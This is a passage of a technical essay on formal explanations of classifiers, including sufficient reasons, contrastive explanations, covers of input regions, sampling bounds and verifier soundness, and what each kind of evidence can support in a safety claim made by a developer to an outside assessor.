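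In their example, a lender accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property. Alice is employed but is not male and owns no property, so the lender rejects her. "If Alice owned property, the lender would accept her" is true because the closest input in which she owns property changes nothing else. It is true even though the lender would reject her if she owned property but had no job, because that input is further away. The conjunctive counterfactual "If Alice owned property and were employed, the lender would accept her" makes the employment condition explicit, and it holds whatever her sex or address.

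Ignatiev and colleagues turned this account into an explanation that lists every input of another class at the smallest possible Hamming distance. For (1,0,0), the list contains (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), which they shorten to "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1". The shortened form would be false as a guarantee about all inputs, because (0,1,0) is in class 0.

Listing all the closest inputs takes much longer than finding one conjunctive counterfactual. For tree ensembles, the mean time was 51.9 seconds, even with the 428 unfinished attempts counted as only five minutes each. The comparison is not like for like, because the faster method returns a single witness with its region. The researchers didn't attempt the list for neural networks, because with real-valued features there can be infinitely many closest inputs.

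### Five types of counterfactual

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) started from nine properties one might want from a counterfactual, proved which combinations are impossible, and arrived at five types. Their "sufficient" reasons are values that are enough to avoid the instance's class, whereas a sufficient reason in the usual sense guarantees that class.

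Their example is a classifier that recommends an outing. It picks the beach if the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the weather is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. The table applies the five types to a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, where the classifier picks the cinema. The last column shows how much computation it takes to check each type when all features are binary and the classifier is a logical formula.

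| Type | What the set of values does | Examples | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous sufficient | putting these new values into the instance changes its class | {skiing}, {hot} | one run |
| Sceptical sufficient | all values are new, and every input that has them avoids the class | {hot} | coNP-complete |
| Global sufficient | every input that has them avoids the class | {hot}, {freezing, skiing} | coNP-complete |
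| Sceptical necessary | replacing all of these original values, with any others, changes the class | none | one run |
| Global necessary | every input that lacks any of them avoids the class | none | coNP-complete |

The value "skiing" is only a credulous reason because it changes the classifier's choice from the cinema on a freezing day but not on a mild one. Adding "freezing" makes it a global reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every credulous reason consists of the new values in some global reason. In the conjunctive counterfactual, the features in Y take the new values and those in H keep their old ones. If H is empty, as with "hot", the reason is sceptical.

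Sceptical necessary reasons are easy to check only for binary features, where there is only one way to change all the values. With more values per feature, the check becomes coNP-complete. Lara's weight and blood type, for instance, are not a sceptical necessary reason for her diagnosis, because only three of the six ways of changing both reverse it.

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people best because one short set covers many changes, though they did not test this on users. Necessary reasons may not exist, as the cinema example shows, whereas credulous and global sufficient reasons always do. Nearly all the tools they reviewed return credulous reasons. One run can confirm a credulous reason, but it guarantees the new class only at the witness.

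## What each kind of explanation can support in a safety claim

A safety claim about a classifier usually has the form "no input in this region gives an unsafe output":

∀x in C: f(x) is not in U.

Here C is the region, such as every image a camera can produce in daylight, and U is the set of unsafe classes. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier's task in the same way, as proving that some score stays above zero for every input in C.

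One input in C with an unsafe class refutes the claim, and anyone who can run the classifier can confirm this. No collection of witnesses can establish the claim, because each one concerns a single input. A sufficient reason for a safe class establishes the claim for the inputs in C that share the instance's values on the fixed features.

A sufficient reason can also guarantee more than a safety claim needs. If "brake" and "slow down" are both safe, a reason that guarantees "brake" may have to fix features that matter only for telling the two apart. Merging the safe classes before computing the reason removes the need to fix those features.

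After merging, the safety claim for the whole of C is itself a sufficiency claim with no features fixed. A developer who can prove it directly doesn't need an explanation. Sufficient reasons are useful when the claim is false somewhere in C, or too hard to prove all at once, because they identify parts of C where it holds.

### Adding up regions

Suppose class 1 is safe and class 0 is unsafe in the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5. The claim that no input gives class 0 is false, since (0,1,0) does. But the two minimal sufficient reasons at (1,1,1) cover all the safe inputs:

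| Region | Inputs it contains |
|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |
| x₃ = 1 | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) |

The regions overlap at (1,1,1), which is harmless. An engineer can now claim that the output is safe whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or x₃ is 1, and can add a guard that rejects every other input. The guard never rejects a safe input, because the two regions contain all five safe inputs.

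A program can build such a cover for other classifiers. It picks an input in C that no region covers yet and runs the classifier on it. An unsafe output refutes the claim. If the output is safe, the program finds a sufficient reason for it, adds the corresponding region to the cover, and repeats the process. With finitely many inputs, the program eventually either refutes the claim or completes the cover.

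The number of regions in the cover can grow exponentially with the number of features. The earlier classifier has 20 binary features in ten pairs and outputs class 1 if every pair contains a 1. If an input has exactly one 1 in each pair, changing any of those ten 1s changes the class, so every sufficient reason for that input includes all ten. There are 1,024 such inputs, and no region covers two of them, so the cover needs at least 1,024 regions. With 50 pairs, it would need about 10¹⁵.

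The rule "every pair contains a 1" takes only ten conditions of the form a + b ≥ 1, though, and a verifier that accepts such conditions could check the whole region in one query. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition's specification language could not express linear constraints on the inputs and outputs until a new version appeared in 2026.

Someone must also check that the regions together cover all of C, which is another coNP-complete problem for an arbitrary list of regions. The check is easy if the developer produces the regions by repeatedly splitting C in two, because the two parts of each split always cover the region that was split.

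With real-valued features, fixing x₃ at exactly 1 covers a slice with no thickness, so finitely many such regions can't fill C. The remedy is to replace exact values with inequalities, which Marques-Silva describes as a well-established generalisation. In the real-valued small network, with features from 0 to 1, the region x₃ = 1 can grow to x₃ ≥ 0.5, and the region x₁ = x₂ = 1 can grow to x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ 0.75. These boxes still miss some safe inputs, such as (1, 0.5, 0), because the boundary between the classes slopes.

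### Objections to relying on sufficient reasons

The argument for basing safety claims on sufficient reasons is that they have the right logical form. They cover untested inputs, including any an attacker might pick, and they don't depend on how often each input occurs.

A program computes a sufficient reason at one instance, but the reason holds for every input with the same values on the fixed features. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized". Critics object that a sufficient reason explains only one instance, but they would have a stronger case if they objected that it can cover very few inputs. With 60 binary features, a reason that fixes 20 of them covers only about a millionth of the inputs.

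The guarantee also depends on which values the free features may take. The definition in *Slice and Explain* (2026) sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and the one Boumazouza and colleagues use covers only a chosen neighbourhood of the instance. In the small network, {1,2} is sufficient at (1,1,1) as long as x₃ can't be negative. If a faulty sensor reports x₃ = −1, then y = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the output is unsafe. {3} remains sufficient whatever the other two sensors report.

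Limits on individual features are at least easy to enforce. A program can check every incoming value and switch to a fallback when one is out of range. A radius around a test image is harder to use, because a new photograph of the same road sign will usually differ from the old one by far more than 0.01 per pixel. A proof for such a radius is evidence that the system resists small disturbances, but it is little evidence of how the system will handle the images it actually receives.

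Another criticism of sufficient reasons is that they can include nearly all the features. Bassan and colleagues repeat it and add that reasons which must hold at every input often include almost every feature. A large reason is still a valid guarantee, but it covers only a small region of inputs. A reason that includes every feature covers a single input, so it establishes no more than running the classifier once on that input would. An assessor should therefore ask for the size of the region as well as the proof.

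The objection I find hardest to answer is that the proof describes the model and not the world, and the method alone cannot fix this.

A proof that a network outputs "stop" whenever certain pixels have certain values doesn't show that every such image contains a stop sign. In Darwiche's example, three white pixels guarantee the answer 0 whether or not the image contains a digit. Contrastive explanations have the same limitation. Either kind can reveal that a model depends on the wrong thing, but someone who knows the application has to recognise it as wrong and decide which outputs are unsafe.

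### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Contrastive explanations have practical advantages over proofs. Anyone can check one with a single run. They expose specific faults, and an engineer can rerun the same witness after each repair. They also show what would have prevented a failure.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between two goals an engineer may have after a failure, reproducing it and avoiding it. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles, and the car hits obstacle 6. With only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, it crashes in the same way, so these three are enough to reproduce the failure. But removing obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing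 1 and 3 together does prevent it.

Their "sufficient explanation" is a much weaker claim than a sufficient reason. It requires the crash to happen when the other obstacles are removed, which one simulation can confirm. A sufficient reason requires the crash to happen wherever the other obstacles are placed. An engineer who keeps obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and moves the others may well find more crashes, but has to simulate each scene to know whether it ends in one.

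The hitting-set duality may not hold here either, because an extra obstacle may make the car swerve out of danger, which would violate monotonicity. The complement relation still holds, because removing a set of obstacles prevents the crash exactly when the remaining obstacles are not enough to cause it.

Yaacov and colleagues search for a set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. They first simulate 50 random removals and rank each obstacle by the size of the smallest removal that included it and changed the outcome. They then remove obstacles in that order until the outcome changes, and trim the set. They tested this on 15 track configurations in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes per configuration and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The method needed fewer simulations than trying all sets in order of size, but the reduction varied a lot. The number of simulations fell from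 300 to 66 on one track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on another with 19.

They then used these sets to look for a similar scene without the crash by moving only the obstacles in the set. With 400 simulations per crash, the new scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting than those from random search or from DeCaF, a tool that learns from earlier passes and failures. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for DeCaF and 1.07 for random search.

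The definition of success needs care in a safety claim, because removing the obstacles counts as a success if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it crashes into a different obstacle. A scene without a crash shows that this failure was avoidable, but it does not show that the controller is safe on other tracks.

### Ruling out one dangerous mistake

Some errors matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may do little harm, but one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit could kill someone. The smallest change to the image that alters its classification may produce the less harmful mistake, in which case a search for that change would miss the dangerous one.

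*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that lets the user name the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects that class's score. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without the dangerous class's score reaching the original class's. Letting more pixels change can only make the guarantee harder to keep, so ViTaX can use binary search, which needs at most ten calls to the verifier for an image of 784 pixels.

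By the complement relation, the pixels outside this set are a sufficient reason, within ε, for "not a 60 km/h sign". A safety claim with one unsafe class has exactly this form. Wang and colleagues sometimes say the result shows that the original class persists, which goes too far. Their experiments compare only the original class with the dangerous one, so a third class could still be predicted. An optional extra condition would exclude that, but they left it out because it can be too restrictive.

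On handwritten digits, ViTaX took 12 seconds per image and returned 121 pixels on average. VeriX, which rules out every other class, took 700 seconds and returned 472. ViTaX returns pixels that may change, while VeriX returns pixels that must stay fixed, which leaves 312 free to change. A larger ViTaX set is therefore better for assurance, although Wang and colleagues count ViTaX's smaller set as the better explanation. If both runs allowed changes of the same size, VeriX's guarantee covered more pixels as well as more classes. ViTaX's advantages are its speed and its focus on the pixels most likely to cause the dangerous mistake.

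Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, taking about a minute per image. For these networks they switched to a verification method called CP-Star, citing a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. An assessor should therefore find out whether such a result is proved for every change within ε or only holds with high probability.

### Systems that keep running

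Many safety claims concern a system that receives new inputs indefinitely. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) extends both kinds of explanation to such systems. It replaces features with events, such as a particular request at a particular time, and replaces the class with whether the whole infinite run meets a specification.

One example is an arbiter that decides which of two users gets a shared resource. Because of a fault, user 2 never gets access again once user 1 has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, and the specification requires user 2 to get access eventually, then user 1's request at the first step is a sufficient reason for the violation. Nothing either user does later can prevent the violation, so the engineer knows to repair the arbiter rather than change the users' behaviour.

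Checking that a given run violates the specification takes polynomial time, provided the run ends in a repeating cycle and so has a finite description. Checking a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and it contains NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. As with ReLU networks, the hardness proof uses the empty set, which is a sufficient reason exactly when every run meets the specification.

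A minimal sufficient reason may not exist when there are infinitely many events. Suppose user 1 makes a request at every step and the effect to explain is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of those requests is sufficient and remains sufficient if one is removed, so none of these sets is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow a reason to be a property of the run, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that a single weakest property of this kind always exists. It describes all the input sequences that produce the effect, so it replaces a list of regions with one description, although computing it can take time exponential in the length of the specification.

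They report that the hitting-set duality fails in this setting, and attribute this to the system's role alongside the specification. The failure seems better explained by the infinite number of events. Each input sequence produces exactly one run, so the system and the specification together still act as a single function, and the complement relation holds. The proof fails because, with infinitely many events, a contrastive set doesn't have to contain a minimal contrastive set. In the example with infinitely many requests, there are no minimal sets of either kind.

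The prototype checked seven small benchmarks in about 0.4 seconds each, but each system and specification had to be written into the program by hand.

### What random sampling can support

Sampling seems a reasonable compromise when a proof is infeasible. The assessor fixes the features in S, draws N random completions and runs the classifier on each. If a fraction p of all completions is unsafe, the chance of drawing no unsafe ones is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N draws with no unsafe completions support the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/N.

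A million clean runs therefore bound the rate at about three in a million. With 30 free binary features there are 2³⁰ completions, or about 1.07 billion, so more than 3,000 of them could still be unsafe. If only one is unsafe, a million random samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 3.2 billion samples, three times the number of tests needed to check every completion once.

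A bound of three failures in a million may be acceptable for a film recommender, but at that rate a system that makes a billion decisions a day could fail 3,000 times daily. The bound holds only if the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the samples. It doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one unsafe completion and will look for it deliberately.

The developer should also commit to a set before the assessor draws the samples. Otherwise, the developer could test 20 candidate sets and report whichever passes. If each set had a failure rate of exactly 3/N, about one would pass by luck.

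Tools that estimate sufficiency from samples often return sets of features that fail the strict test. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports a logical check of Anchors, a popular tool that looks for features that settle a prediction. For boosted trees, the set was not sufficient in 80.5% of cases on census income data, 84.4% on the Compas reoffending data and over 99% on two other datasets, but only 3% on a lending dataset. The check can be criticised for treating every combination of values as possible and counting a single unlikely exception as a failure. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism and says that later results were less negative on average when the check accounted for how features are related.

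### When a search finds nothing

Adversarial attacks find many counterexamples that random sampling would miss, because they follow the slope of the network's scores towards the decision boundary. But a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately hid counterexamples in networks. They trained the networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded any planted input that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. The experiment shows that a developer could hide failures this way on purpose, but not how often ordinary training does so.

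A complete verifier always determines whether a counterexample exists if it has enough time. When it reports that none exists, it has ruled out every input in the region. If it runs out of time, the result supports a safety claim no more than a failed search does.

All this assumes that the verifier is correct, and the hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Comparing tools doesn't always catch such bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported verifying every property in a set of vision transformer problems, and no other tool could produce a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. A proof that a separate program can check would guard against this, but it would add the storage and checking time described earlier.

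### Who has to do the work

When a developer makes a claim and an outside assessor checks it, the form of the claim determines how the work divides between them:

| Claim | The developer supplies | The assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Changing these features can cause an unsafe output | one altered input | runs the model once |
| These features guarantee a safe output | a proof | checks the proof against the model's weights |
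| No input in the region gives an unsafe output | a proof for the region, or for each part of it | checks every proof, and that the parts cover the region |
| Fewer than 3 in N inputs give an unsafe output | a claim fixed in advance | draws N random inputs and runs the model on each |

The evidence in the first row is the easiest to check, but a developer has little reason to supply evidence against its own safety claim, so the assessor or an outside critic will usually have to search for the witness. The verification competition requires whoever alleges a violation to prove it. That rule is sensible for settling disagreements between tools, but it would be too generous for safety claims, because a claim would stand whenever nobody had refuted it. Critics should have to produce the input when they allege a failure, but a developer should also have to prove any claim that there are no failures.

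If the developer supplies no proof, the assessor has to repeat the verification, which can take as much computation as it took the developer. The assessor also needs access to the weights. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can check a witness or draw a sample, but can't check a proof about the model's internal calculations. The weights have to be those of the model in use, since a proof about an earlier version doesn't apply to a retrained one.

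The developer and the assessor must also interpret the claim the same way. Ladner and colleagues say that the competition's older specification language had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and shared parsers. The organisers also ignored the outputs that tools reported for their counterexamples, some of which were missing or wrong, and computed them from the inputs instead. An assessor should likewise compute the output for a developer's witness from its input.

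A developer may also claim that a circuit inside the network accounts for a behaviour. One input on which the circuit and the full network disagree by more than the tolerance refutes the claim. Agreement on test inputs doesn't establish it, as Hadad and colleagues found with vision models.

To use a circuit in a safety claim, the developer needs to prove that the circuit's output is safe throughout a region of inputs, and that the network's output stays close enough to the circuit's throughout the same region. Suppose an output is safe when its score is above zero. If the circuit's score never falls below 0.2 in that region, and the network's score never differs from it by more than 0.1, then the network's score there is always at least 0.1. The first proof may be much easier than a direct proof about the network, because the circuit is smaller. The second still involves the whole network,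 so the assessor still has to check a claim about all of it.

A developer may instead claim that switching off a circuit prevents a dangerous behaviour. This is also a claim about every input. It can fail because other components may be enough to produce the behaviour without the circuit, just as removing obstacle 3 didn't prevent the crash. A single input on which the behaviour persists refutes the claim, so the developer has to rule out every such input to establish it.
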